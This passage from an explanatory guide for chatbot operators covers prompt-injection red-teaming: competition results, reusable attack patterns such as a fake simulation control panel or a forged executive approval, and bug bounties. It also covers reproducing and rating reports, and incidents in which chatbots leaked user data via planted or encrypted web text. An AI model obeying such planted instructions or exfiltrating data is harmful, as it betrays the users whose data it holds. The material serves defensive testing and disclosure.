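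Attacks that have worked on strong models are the most useful to a tester. The 44 attacks in the sample that had worked on Opus 4.5 also worked on every other model, with success rates between 44 and 81 per cent. None of those that had worked on Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues have published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models. Passing them is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot running on one of those closed models is safe. The researchers keep the full set private to prevent misuse, but offer to run it against models on request.

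A tester can also borrow attacks from other kinds of product. In the Arena, near-identical versions of one text telling the model it was in a simulation with a control panel worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* describes a similar pattern among 1,433 winning attacks from another competition. A fake approval from a vice-president could get a claim past an expenses assistant, and much the same trick could make a supply agent multiply an order by 50.

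The targets in competitions have become more like real products. In a Microsoft competition held between December 2024 and February 2025, researchers attacked specific defences (*Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, 2025). In a much larger one that spring, participants made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times, according to Gray Swan (2025). The latest, IPI Black, began in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Reflection AI, one of its sponsors, describes the targets as production agent software, whereas earlier contests mostly tested a model in an invented setting.

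Who takes part may limit what such contests can show. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that fewer people are able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents requires more technical skill than tricking a chatbot did. In the Arena, a few skilled participants already disproportionately influenced the results. If the best attackers lose interest, success rates will fall even without any improvement in the models.

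No public contest can replace a test of the operator's own chatbot, because the organisers choose the tools and the data. They also plant the text in material that the agent reads, so the results don't cover Alice's route.

### Receiving a report and confirming the fix

Outsiders may find a flaw that the operator's own tests missed, and they need somewhere to report it. Fu and colleagues had trouble finding such a contact for ChatGLM. Large companies also pay for reports. Ticong (2026) writes in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* that OpenAI's new top reward is nearly $172,000, for exceptional critical flaws. The library can't match that, but it can publish a monitored contact address and promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith.

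The operator should ask for the attack as a file, because an email program or web form may delete the invisible characters and leave only a harmless sentence. The date, the settings, the complete conversation and the number of failed attempts are also useful. The operator then repeats the attack on a test account with marker data. Successful attacks often fail when rerun, so one or two failures are no reason to reject the report.

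Raters can disagree about severity even when they have the same facts, as Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database did over EchoLeak. A rating should depend mainly on what the attacker obtains, what the victim has to do, whether the victim would notice, and how many users a single planted text can reach. Mistral's "medium" for the LeChat flaw was reasonable in September 2024, when a user had to paste the prompt and only one conversation was at risk. Two months later, LeChat had web search, so a web page could have supplied the prompt, and the same flaw would have deserved a higher rating. A low success rate should reduce the rating only a little if the attacker can easily try again.

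The test for a fix depends on what the operator changed. A change to the chat window can be tested without getting the model to obey a hidden instruction. The tester displays a reply containing an image from an outside server and checks that server's log, then repeats this in every app and messaging service where the chatbot appears.

Testing a change to the model or a screening program requires repeating the attack many times. If the attack used to work one time in ten, there would be a 35 per cent chance of ten failures in a row even if the change had no effect. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that chance below 5 per cent. The tester should also reword the attack and hide it in other ways, because the new safeguard may recognise only the text that was originally reported. It makes sense to invite the person who found the flaw to try again, as Fu and colleagues did with LeChat.

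Operators can limit the harm while they work on a lasting repair. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how encrypted instructions on a web page made xAI's chatbot Grok send the user's data to an outside address. xAI learned of the flaw in June 2026, and Grok was still leaking data in August. Training a model to refuse such pages may take months, but an operator can stop a chatbot from opening new addresses the day a flaw is reported.
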